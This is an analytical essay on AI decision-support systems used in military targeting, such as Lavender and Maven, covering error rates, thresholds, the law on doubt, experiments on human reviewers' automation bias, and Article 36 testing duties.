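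Take a population of 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. The system flags 90 per cent of the fighters, which is 27,000 people, and 1 per cent of the remaining 970,000, which is 9,700. It has nominated 36,700 people, and 26 per cent of them are civilians. Reviewers then reject half of the wrong nominations and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the right ones. That leaves 4,850 civilians and 25,650 fighters, so 16 per cent of the people still on the list are civilians. (Only experiments can show whether real reviewers catch as many as half.)

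The table adds a lower and a higher threshold, with invented but plausible error rates. The reviewers are equally good in each case.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Civilian share of nominations | Civilian share after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: flags 97% of fighters and 4% of civilians | 29,100 | 900 | 38,800 | 57% | 41% |
| Middle: flags 90% of fighters and 1% of civilians | 27,000 | 3,000 | 9,700 | 26% | 16% |
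| High: flags 70% of fighters and 0.2% of civilians | 21,000 | 9,000 | 1,940 | 8% | 5% |

At the high threshold, the system flags 7,760 fewer civilians than at the middle one, but it also misses 6,000 more fighters. Some of those fighters will go on to kill people, so a commander cannot treat the misses as harmless.

The averages in the table do not show how doubtful the last names on each list are. Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 13,760 people, 56 per cent of whom are civilians. Of those added by lowering it from middle to low, 93 per cent are civilians. An officer who knows only that three-quarters of the list are fighters would not realise that the people near the bottom are more likely to be civilians than not.

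Sources told +972 Magazine that thresholds changed. One officer said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting for more. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, he said, the machine began to propose civil defence workers and police officers as targets. If this is true, the finding that 90 per cent of a sample were correctly identified was valid only for the threshold used for that sample. A force can guard against this by requiring a senior officer to approve any change to the threshold, and by having analysts investigate some of the people just above the new threshold before anyone attacks them.

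### Two error rates under one name

Wolf defines the false positive rate as the rate at which a system classes people who are not targets as targets. In the worked example that is 1 per cent, since the system flags 9,700 of 970,000 civilians. But his illustrations use the share of nominations that are wrong, which is 26 per cent in the worked example. He describes a system in which two out of ten proposed targets are wrong, and he treats a 99 per cent chance that a flagged person is a fighter as a false positive rate of 1 in 100.

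The share of nominations that are wrong can be much higher than the false positive rate. If 10 per cent of Lavender's reported 37,000 nominations were wrong, it flagged 3,700 people by mistake. Out of some 2.3 million residents, that is a false positive rate of less than 0.2 per cent. A spokesman who wanted to reassure the public could quote only the lower figure, although both describe the same list.

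The share of wrong nominations matters for the law on doubt because an attacker has to decide whether a particular flagged person is a civilian. That share depends on how rare fighters are, as it did with the buildings. If only 3,000 of the million adults were fighters, the same system would still have a false positive rate of 1 per cent, but 79 per cent of the people it flagged would be civilians. Under Wolf's definition, a false positive rate of 1 per cent might not be high enough to make an attack indiscriminate.

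Planners can still use the false positive rate to predict how many civilians the system will flag in a new place, because it usually varies less from place to place than the share of nominations that are wrong. The prediction depends on civilians there behaving much like those in the tests.

### Classifying and reviewing

When the system runs, it can also flag someone who does not show the chosen features. Wolf treats this as a malfunction, separate from the weakness of the features. Bad records have a similar effect. +972 Magazine's sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. In these cases, the features may be good evidence against someone else. An analyst can catch the mistake by tracing the main pieces of evidence back to their source and comparing a second identifier, such as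 a date of birth.

Wolf describes two ways a reviewer can find the remaining errors. One is a plausibility test, in which the reviewer looks at some of the data and asks whether the result makes sense. This depends on the reviewer having enough time and being able to understand what the software has done. The other is to check a feature the software has not already used, for instance by looking at recent drone footage of a person it flagged from phone records.

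The reported check on Lavender was of the second type, but it was probably weak. The officers assumed that women did not belong to the military wings. If women make up 5 per cent of the 9,700 civilians in the worked example, a reviewer who rejects every woman removes 485 people and leaves 9,215 civilian men on the list. The civilian share of the list falls only from 26 to 25 per cent.

### Finding the person on the list

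A soldier who sees an enemy uniform decides that the wearer is a target and locates him at the same moment. With a system like Lavender, these are separate steps. An office decides that a certain man is a fighter, and someone else must later establish that he is the person in a certain building. Wolf points out that established targeting procedures do not distinguish between the two steps, probably because a force has rarely needed both for the same target.

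The second step also uses proxy features. Human Rights Watch argues that a phone is a poor substitute for its owner, particularly in a war, when people change devices and numbers in a hurry. It also considers the two usual ways of locating a phone, from the cell towers it can reach or from its GPS data, too inaccurate on their own for precision attacks. One of +972 Magazine's sources said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". Listening for a male voice could reveal that the target's wife had the phone, but not that his son did. If the force has a recording of the target, comparing the voices might reveal that too.

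Estimates based on phone data can also miss people. Human Rights Watch examined another Israeli tool, which used phone locations to estimate how many residents had left each of 620 blocks of Gaza. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, and the tool could miss a family that was still at home but couldn't charge its phones. Planners might then think a block was nearly empty.

Faces are more closely tied to a person than phones are, but a force must still set a threshold for how close a match has to be. A higher threshold produces fewer false identifications but misses more of the people the force wants. Ynet, an Israeli news site, relays a New York Times report that Israel used facial recognition in Gaza to find wanted people. It says soldiers blindfolded and interrogated the Palestinian poet Musab Abu Toha about a month into the war, after AI had picked him out as a suspect. Soldiers can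 question someone they detain, but they lose that chance if the person is killed in an air strike.

Errors in the two steps compound. In the worked example, 84 per cent of the people still on the list after review are fighters. If the tracking tool is right nine times in ten about who is in the house, the chance that a strike hits a house with a listed fighter inside is 0.84 × 0.9, or about 76 per cent, so roughly one strike in four would hit a house without one.

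Being wrong about who is present does not always make a strike unlawful. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* gives the example of a group made up entirely of enemy fighters. An attacker may strike the group even if the commander he is looking for is probably somewhere else, because everyone there is a lawful target. But if a fighter is away from his family home, there is usually no lawful target there. +972 Magazine reports that Israeli strikes sometimes destroyed homes when the target was not inside, because officers had not verified the information in real time. A fresh check shortly before the strike would catch this error, and a force that can wait for a man to come home can usually make one.

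### How sure must an attacker be?

Checks reduce doubt but seldom remove it, so a commander has to decide whether the remaining doubt is too great to attack. In cases of doubt, Article 50(1) requires that people be presumed civilian, and Article 52(3) requires the same for objects such as schools and houses. Read literally, Article 50(1) would rule out an attack on a person if there were the slightest doubt about their status. Schmitt and Schauss argue that this reading would contradict what states have always done, and hardly anyone defends it.

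The drafters did not settle how much doubt should prevent an attack. Schmitt and Schauss recount that Belgium and the United Kingdom wanted the presumption of civilian status to last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose the person was about to commit a hostile act. Australia wanted it to last until someone had established the person's status. The conference adopted neither proposal.

States have since required different levels of certainty. Under the British manual, people must be presumed civilian only if the doubt is "substantial", and this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. American rules of engagement in Iraq required "reasonable certainty". In 2013, the United States adopted "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, but as policy rather than as a legal requirement. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War,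 2023), Schmitt welcomes the revised American manual's presumption of civilian status. The manual still allows an attack despite some doubt, provided the commander decides in good faith on the available information and takes feasible precautions to verify the target.

The judges in the Galić case held that an attacker may not target a person when it is not reasonable, in the circumstances, to believe that he is a combatant. An ICRC guide adds that the standard must reflect the certainty that the attacker can reasonably achieve, given the intelligence, the urgency and the harm that a mistake would cause. A patrol under fire can achieve much less certainty than a planning cell with hours to decide.

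Scholars have proposed more exact standards for how certain an attacker must be. According to Schmitt and Schauss, Geoffrey Corn borrows the levels of proof that American police need for searches and arrests. Under his proposal, reasonable suspicion is enough to attack what looks like regular enemy forces. Attacking normally civilian objects requires probable cause, and attacking civilians who may be taking part in the fighting requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely than not to be doing so. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, requires at least a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant, and more certainty when a mistake would be worse. He considers it worse to kill an innocent person than to spare a dangerous one who may kill later. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies that belief is a troublesome standard, that the minimum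 should be a preponderance of the evidence, and that the difference between killing and letting die should carry no extra weight.

Schmitt and Schauss reject fixed thresholds. They multiply the value of what the attack is meant to achieve by the chance of achieving it, and compare the result with the value of the unintended harm multiplied by the chance of causing it:

V(effect) × P(effect) > V(harm) × P(harm)

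Suppose that a strike will certainly kill whoever is there and nobody else, and count the harm of killing one civilian as 1. If killing a fighter is also worth 1, the formula requires the attacker to be more than 50 per cent sure that the target is a fighter. If the suspect is a commander whose death is worth 5, anything above 17 per cent is enough, so the attacker could kill someone who is probably a civilian. That is very hard to reconcile with a duty to treat people as civilians in case of doubt. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically, and they accept that speculation is never enough. But the formula needs a higher minimum than that. Haque's standard of reasonable belief is better than "more likely than not", because a force that approved everyone at 51 per cent could find that nearly half the people it had deliberately killed were civilians.

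Haque and the formula both demand more certainty when the target matters less, as with junior fighters. If killing one is worth only 0.1, the formula requires 91 per cent certainty, which the list in the worked example, at 84 per cent after review, would not meet. In Gaza, the army reportedly checked junior suspects less carefully than commanders. One intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that it was worth an analyst's time to verify a senior commander, but that for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". Saving analysts' time for commanders makes some sense, since a mistaken strike on a supposed commander may kill many bystanders, but it does not explain why the army would attack junior suspects it had not checked.

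Another officer defended the practice by saying that the results were statistically fine. Relying on statistics is not wrong in itself, because all evidence about targets, even a uniform, is a matter of probability. But the rule on doubt protects each person separately. If a force knows that one in six people on its list is a civilian, and another hour's work would identify many of those civilians, it has reason to doubt every name it has not checked.

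## How well do human reviewers catch the errors of AI?

Armed forces that use decision-support AI usually answer worries about its errors by pointing to the human who approves each target. Renato Wolf's *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* describes this reviewer's role in verification as finding civilians the software has wrongly nominated as targets and rejecting those nominations. The protection reviewers give depends on their catch rate, the share of wrong nominations they reject. Evidence from real targeting cells is scarce, so most of what is known comes from experiments.

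### Wrong advice in simulated targeting

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how well 9,000 adults in nine countries could identify aircraft in pictures. They had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. Over-reliance on the AI varied with knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little are the most overconfident. A short introductory course might therefore make some reviewers worse at catching the AI's errors.

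Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that when the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18 per cent.

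The cadets caught fewer than 92 per cent of the AI's errors, because anyone whose first answer was wrong already agreed with the wrong advice and had nothing to change. In untimed practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, little better than chance. If both groups did as well in the experiment itself, the cadets rejected about 69 of every 100 wrong recommendations (77 minus 8) and the public about 34 (52 minus 18). On this rough estimate, the cadets' advantage came mostly from recognising aircraft better, and less from keeping their correct answers when the AI disagreed.

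Kahn and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that military training may explain the cadets' results. The cadets had also volunteered, more of them studied technical subjects, and they took the test three years after the public did. The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure would overstate the loss of real targets, because the advice was correct in only about half the trials, so the figure must include many people who already had the right answer.

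*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. Participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it had been marked enemy or civilian, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and its opinions were random.

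When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. In those cases, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. When the robot agreed, people almost never changed their answer, and their confidence rose by about 16 percentage points, although the robot's agreement was no evidence that they were right.

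Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task as a model of real targeting. Participants had no file to reopen and nobody to ask, so they could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory. Those who were more confident in their first answer were more likely to keep it. The experiment is good evidence of how reviewers behave when they have nothing but memory to check the advice against.

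### Soldiers who distrust the software

The largest of these experiments with military personnel, by contrast, found no automation bias. Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes less readily when the information came from software than when it came from intelligence officers, especially if many civilians were likely to die. More detailed information removed the difference.

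This result is useful evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes, but it measures their willingness to approve proposals, not how many errors they catch. Suppose officers distrust software and approve only 70 of every 100 proposals it makes, compared with 80 of every 100 from analysts. If 10 of the software's 100 proposals are civilian and officers reject these at the same rate as real targets, they will still approve seven of the 10 and will reject 27 real targets. Reviewers protect civilians efficiently only if they reject a larger share of the wrong proposals than of the right ones.

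The finding about detail is ambiguous for the same reason. Extra information may have helped officers recognise sound proposals, or it may have made every proposal look better supported.

An Australian study by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, measured how often 81 trainee officers were right to shoot or hold fire. The trainees watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone approached friendly troops. Some clips had labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Trainees decided correctly in 78 per cent of cases with clear footage and 69 per cent with blurred footage, and the labels had no statistically significant effect on accuracy with either kind of footage.

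The trainees apparently relied on what they saw, and many said they stopped believing the labels after the first obvious mistake. But they sometimes misjudged what they saw. In the clear version of one scene, the researchers' model gave a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision when the stranger carried a rifle, but only 32 per cent when he carried an oddly shaped camera. A correct label could have prevented some of these mistaken shootings if the trainees had heeded it. With only 81 people, the study could have missed a modest effect of the labels, particularly in the blurred clips, where more trainees said the labels had influenced them.

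Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a case in which people died because a crew rejected a computer's output. In their account, the Aegis system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as an airliner and the crew overrode it. Thompson and her co-authors, however, partly blame the system. Training that only teaches reviewers to be suspicious of software could make them more likely to override it when it is right.

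### Human-AI teams outside the armed forces

Far more evidence comes from medicine, business and other civilian work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that these teams scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) above people alone and 0.23 below the better of the two. When people were better than the AI at the task, the teams scored 0.46 above people alone, but when the AI was better, they scored 0.54 below the AI alone.

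The studies are already old for this field. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that they appeared between 2020 and 2023, and that the average loss disappears among those from 2022–23. It also notes that teams that created content tended to gain, while the losses came in tasks where people made decisions, as they do when they approve a target.

Very accurate software is not in itself a reason to dispense with reviewers. In many experiments, people can change the AI's answer in either direction, and the score counts all errors alike. A targeting reviewer can usually only reject targets, not add them, so a poor reviewer may reject real targets but will not by herself increase the number of civilians attacked. However, if officers lower the software's threshold for flagging targets because they expect reviewers to remove the extra mistakes, weak review can leave civilians worse off than no review.

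Newer studies have mixed results. In the meta-analysis *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone, though they call the evidence preliminary. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not answered a lawsuit. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and people working with the AI generally did better than people or the AI alone.

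A common proposal is to let software handle the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a test of this with 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's two leading answers helped them considerably on the questions it had got right but did not clearly help on the others, and people who saw the model's answers adopted wrong ones more often than not. A force that shows reviewers the software's verdict when it sends them doubtful targets may get little from the review.

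### Time, workload and rare errors

Wolf expects a reviewer's success to depend on the time available, selection and training, working hours, and whether the reviewer can understand the system. This is plausible, but the experiments do not show how many more errors a reviewer would catch with another ten minutes. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked and still deferred to the robot, because they had nothing more to examine. Extra time helps a reviewer who can read a file or call in a drone. The 20 seconds reported for Lavender reviews would hardly be enough to open a file, although Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong.

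Rare errors are harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If a reviewer handles 48 nominations a day and one in ten is wrong, she will encounter about five errors a day. If one in a thousand is wrong, she will encounter one about every 21 working days, after approving roughly a thousand sound targets in a row. Experiments in which half the advice is wrong may therefore overstate the share of errors that reviewers would catch when using good software. Better software may still lead to fewer mistaken attacks, but a force can't assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of the errors that remain.

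Reviewers who rely too much on AI are often making a rational trade-off between the effort of checking and its benefit, according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). An analyst gains little from checking carefully if her superiors count approvals per shift and she never hears about the civilians she failed to identify. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues add in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that people may defer to a machine to protect themselves from guilt, since it seems to share the blame.

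Feedback could help reviewers catch more errors. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that the human–AI teams in Vaccaro's review may have performed poorly partly because participants had too little chance to learn from outcomes. Such learning is especially difficult in war, because after a strike on a house, a reviewer may never find out who was inside.

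One inexpensive measure is to make reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the software's. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. It is no cure, since the participants in the aircraft and drone experiments also answered first and many still switched. Explanations of the AI's reasoning have a weaker record. A meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found that they added little to the benefit of AI advice alone, and that studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. (Displayed confidence figures don't reliably help either.)

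### A second look or a second source

Wolf describes two kinds of human review. A reviewer can test whether the software's output is plausible using the same data, or check something the software did not use. The second kind usually adds more because it can find errors that come from the data.

A teacher's phone records can make him look like a fighter because his brother is one. An analyst who reads the same records will see the same pattern and may well approve him as a target. If she looks at school attendance records and finds that he taught a class every morning for the past month, she has evidence that does not depend on his brother.

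The gain can be put in numbers. For two checks in a row:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 target nominations are civilians and that a first reviewer, reading phone records, catches 50. The 50 who remain are those whose records look most like a fighter's, so a second reader of the same records might miss 80 per cent of them, leaving 40 civilians on the list. If the second reviewer were instead a drone crew that recognised 60 per cent of civilians, however suspicious their phone records looked, 20 would remain.

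Experts can overlook that an AI's prediction and their own judgement may rest on the same evidence. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement. A targeting officer could similarly count a software score and an analyst's approval as two pieces of evidence when both rest on one intercepted call.

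A plausibility test can still be useful, because people and software may misread the same data in different ways. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different errors that partly cancelled out. To get this benefit, a force has to let reviewers form a judgement before the software's answer can influence them.

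New data may not provide an independent check. Several databases may have copied the same old address, as happened with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and a drone crew told to expect a fighter may mistake a civilian for one. An independent check can also be nearly useless, such as confirming that a suspected fighter is male. Wolf points out that every added check also takes time and will lead reviewers to reject some real targets. A force should therefore choose evidence that would look different if the person were a civilian and, where possible, withhold the software's verdict from whoever collects that evidence.

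### What laboratories leave out

The experiments ask people to judge a case they are given. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a failure that happens earlier, when software presents a single "best" target and filters out the competing possibilities, so the reviewer can't weigh them. Kahn and colleagues also could not measure errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. A reviewer makes this kind of error when she overlooks a family because the software did not mark their house.

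Most participants were students, cadets or members of the public, and sessions often lasted no more than half an hour. They faced no enemy trying to deceive them or kill their colleagues. An analyst at the end of a night shift, with a commander waiting for targets, might do much worse. But real analysts may know the district, and they can ask a colleague or wait for another drone pass. The experiments removed these advantages. The laboratory figures could therefore be too high or too low, and no force should take the cadets' 69 per cent as an estimate for its own staff.

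### When does approval count as a precaution?

Verification is meant to reduce the chance of attacking a civilian by mistake. Human approval that doesn't reduce that chance contributes nothing to verification, though it may still matter for other reasons, such as making someone answerable for the decision. If a reviewer approves every name, or rejects names without regard to the evidence, a force cannot rely on her approval to show that it did everything feasible.

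Measures shown to raise the catch rate are therefore candidates for feasible precautions. Collecting independent evidence is the strongest candidate for planned targets, since there is usually time to do it. Having reviewers record a judgement before they see the software's answer is supported by less evidence but takes very little time. Suppose it takes one minute per case and raises the catch rate from 50 to 55 per cent. If 100 of 1,000 nominated targets were civilians, it would prevent five mistaken attacks for about 17 hours of staff time. Armed forces would normally have to take this step under either reading of "feasible". When a launcher is about to fire, however, even a one-minute delay may be too long.

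Shorter shifts and better training might also help reviewers catch errors, although the experiments do not show how much. The force can decide on both long before an attack, so it can rarely cite urgency as a reason for neglecting them.

If a force has no good evidence that its reviewers catch errors, it should assess the remaining doubt as if nobody had reviewed the list. In the example of a million adults, at the middle threshold, it would have to assume that 26 per cent of the people on its list are civilians. A review that catches half the errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the fighters would reduce that share to 16 per cent.

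## What testing should forces do before and during use?

A force that uses targeting software needs to know how often the software is wrong and how many of its mistakes reviewers catch, and it can only find out by testing. Additional Protocol I does not mention software tests, so lawyers have to derive a duty to test from rules that states wrote for other purposes. At least four rules could provide a basis for that duty.

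| Rule | When it applies | Testing it would call for |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons review, Article 36 | While a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare | Enough to decide whether some or all uses would be unlawful |
| Constant care, Article 57(1) | Throughout military operations | Checks on source data, thresholds and performance between attacks |
| Choice of means and methods, Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | When someone plans or decides on an attack | A comparison with other ways of carrying out the attack |
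| Verification, Article 57(2)(a)(i) | When someone plans or decides on an attack | Error rates for this kind of target in these conditions |

The duty to verify targets is the strongest legal basis for requiring tests. It binds the United States and Israel as customary law, and it applies whether or not software counts as a weapon. If planners treat a building as a target partly because software proposed it, they need to know how reliable such proposals are for that kind of building in that area. Human Rights Watch argues that to carry out the duties in Article 57, an attacker must be able to foresee, with enough confidence, how a system will perform where it is used. But planners who first ask for error rates on the morning of a strike have no time to run a trial, and they might then be excused because the duty covers only what is feasible.

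The duty of constant care starts earlier and lasts longer, but it is too vague to determine how much testing is enough. The rule on means and methods concerns incidental harm, meaning harm to people the attacker was not aiming at. It therefore fits software that recommends a bomb or estimates who lives next to a target, but it fits less well when software mistakes a family for fighters, since the attacker then aims at the family.

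Article 36 applies much earlier, while a state can still refuse to buy the tool, and it applies in peacetime as well as in war. This makes it the natural place for a duty to test, if it covers this kind of software at all.

### Is targeting software a "means of warfare"?

The Protocol does not define "weapon, means or method of warfare". Lawyers used to read "means" and "method" as referring to a weapon's design and the way a force uses it, which would exclude the software analysts use. In 2003 Justin McClelland, an officer who reviewed weapons for the British armed forces, proposed that "means" also include equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force, such as a mine-clearing vehicle.

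Klonowska (2022), a researcher at the Asser Institute, builds on this in a post on the ICRC's law blog. She objects to calling the Article 36 review a "weapons review" because the name implies that everything else is exempt. She proposes four criteria for deciding what needs a review: whether using the item could break international law; whether it will be an integral part of critical decisions such as targeting; whether it interprets or filters information and gives people something to act on, as target recognition software does and a plain video feed does not; and whether the force intends to use it in the conduct of hostilities. One of her examples is facial recognition software that tends to misidentify certain women. Its recommendations could lead to unlawful attacks even though the software doesn't fire weapons.

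Her third criterion is the most useful, because it picks out the point at which software begins to influence what a commander believes. The first is a little circular, since the purpose of the review is to find out whether an item could break the law.

Buchan (2026), a law professor at Reading, reaches a similar result with a shorter argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*. He applies McClelland's definition and concludes that Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy? are all means of warfare, even though people make the final decisions. He excludes software that maps terrain or helps military aircraft navigate, but it is hard to see why, since an air force that can't navigate has little offensive capability. Klonowska's criteria explain the difference better. Her longer study, *Article 36*, calls the position of such software unclear, and Buchan reads her as concluding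 that it is at least a method of warfare and so needs a review.

American practice is narrower. According to Buchan, the United States reviews only "weapons or weapon systems", and a 1979 US Army regulation limits a weapon system's components to those that directly injure or damage. Under that approach, target recognition software might need a legal review if it is built into a missile but not if it runs on a planner's computer, even though the same mistake could kill people in either case.

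The wider reading is better. The treaty lists "means" separately from "weapon", so "means" should cover more than weapons, and Article 36 is meant to stop unlawful tools before they reach a battlefield. But little practice supports this reading. Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons at all, although more than 170 are party to the Protocol.

The United States also denies that Article 36 is customary law and carries out its reviews as a matter of policy. Sources disagree on whether Israel conducts reviews. Buchan lists it among the states known to do so, while an article in *JUSTICE* says that Israel, unlike the United States, has not adopted the practice. Buchan thinks both states must still review new tools before fielding them, because Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions requires states "to respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law.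 That duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, which starts at the study stage and covers all international law that binds the state.

### What a legal review needs from the testers

Article 36 requires a legal judgement, but a lawyer needs test results to decide whether software can distinguish soldiers from civilians. The reviewer can then use those results to set conditions of use. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes well at low speed in good weather, but much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it with a checklist for commanders. For targeting software, the checklist might limit use to vehicles in open country with no snow, and to images less than a week old.

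A good record over many well-chosen cases is real evidence that a system works, even if nobody can explain why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. Buchan is therefore too sceptical in warning that unexplained success may be "more luck than judgement". But the lack of an explanation matters when conditions change, because nobody can then tell whether the system will still perform well.

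Lawyers also disagree about when a force must repeat the review. Under Australia's guidance, reviews of autonomous weapons continue throughout the weapons' life. Buchan requires a new review only after a material change, such as converting software that defends a network into software that attacks the enemy's. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count. For targeting software, the two positions may lead to similar practice, because retraining can change whom the software flags. Even a new threshold should probably count as a material change. In the example of a million adults, moving from the middle to the low threshold quadrupled the number of civilians flagged, with no change to the code.

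### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose software classifies every case in a test correctly. How confident can the force be that its true error rate is below 1 per cent? If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence, that chance has to be at most 5 per cent:

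0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

The force therefore needs about 300 error-free cases. If the software makes one mistake, the force needs 473 cases to support the same claim, and with two mistakes it needs 628. For the weaker claim that the error rate is below 5 per cent, 59 error-free cases are enough.

A test of the minimum size will also reject a lot of good software. A system with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 cases without a mistake. To avoid this, a force should plan a larger test and decide beforehand how many mistakes it will accept. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks right, the test no longer gives 95 per cent confidence.

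The test cases must also be independent. Three hundred pictures of 15 buildings are closer to 15 cases than to 300, and 15 correct answers can't exclude an error rate of 18 per cent. To measure the false positive rate, forces have to use civilian cases, such as farms, schools and shops, because the score on a mixed set could come mostly from recognising tanks.

The reported check on Lavender measured the share of nominations that were wrong. If the "several hundred" names were 300 and 30 of them were wrong, the true error rate could, through chance alone, be anywhere from roughly 7 to 14 per cent. On a list of 37,000 people, that is between about 2,600 and 5,100 wrong names. The sample was large enough to give a fair idea of the average error rate for that list, at that threshold and in those weeks, but far too small to give separate figures for each district, age group or kind of evidence.

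Adding more cases does not show how the software performs in conditions the test left out, so a force that tests on 300 clear summer images does not know how it performs in snow. If the force wants the 1 per cent assurance for each combination of four kinds of target and three kinds of weather, it needs 12 × 299 = 3,588 error-free cases, or 708 at the 5 per cent level. It may reasonably accept the 5 per cent level where later checks are strong, or leave snow out of the tests and forbid the software's use in winter.

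### Cases from the place and season of use

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) describes much of what good testing involves. Its central idea is the "operational design domain", the conditions for which developers built a system and in which it has performed acceptably. Testers must cover the whole domain, including its edges and unusual but realistic cases, and show that the system behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside that domain.

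The directive separates three sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and use the second to judge when it has learned enough. An independent team then checks the finished model on the third. The separation matters because a model can memorise its training examples. If pictures of one barracks appear in all three sets, the model may recognise only that barracks, and its test results would then overstate how well it recognises barracks in general.

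Many developers test far too narrowly. The European Defence Agency's *Toolkits and Frameworks* says developers typically train and test models on only a few selected datasets, in isolation from the larger systems that will use them. Human Rights Watch also warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. Forces may be tempted to use such data in place of local data, especially since Ukraine began opening its battlefield data to allies' AI models in March 2026. But a model's success at finding Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields doesn't establish that it can tell a militia's pickup from a farmer's.

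The accuracy of software can depend heavily on conditions. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. An overall figure like 60 per cent depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose software is right 68 per cent of the time in good weather and 28 per cent in bad. It would average 60 per cent in a test where one case in five had bad weather, but 36 per cent in a winter campaign where four days in five were bad.

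The figures also combine misses with false positives, so a planner can't tell whether Maven mostly overlooked tanks or mostly labelled tractors as tanks.

Those numbers are more than two years old and are poor evidence of how Maven performs today. Human Rights Watch says that in the 2026 campaign against Iran, US forces reportedly used Maven together with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. A language model that summarises reports can make mistakes that no test of image recognition would find. Human Rights Watch also cites Pentagon figures showing that use of Maven rose sharply during the campaign, but heavier use does not show that Maven is accurate.

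### Testing people and software together

Forces need to test analysts and software together, because a targeting process can fail even if each did well in separate tests. The simplest design gives the same cases to analysts alone, to the software alone, and to analysts using the software. In the 2024 figures, analysts alone scored 84 per cent, so analysts using the software would have to beat that for the software to be worth using on grounds of accuracy. A score of 75 per cent would mean they were giving up right answers for wrong ones, while 90 per cent would mean the software was helping, even though it scored much lower than the analysts when each worked alone.

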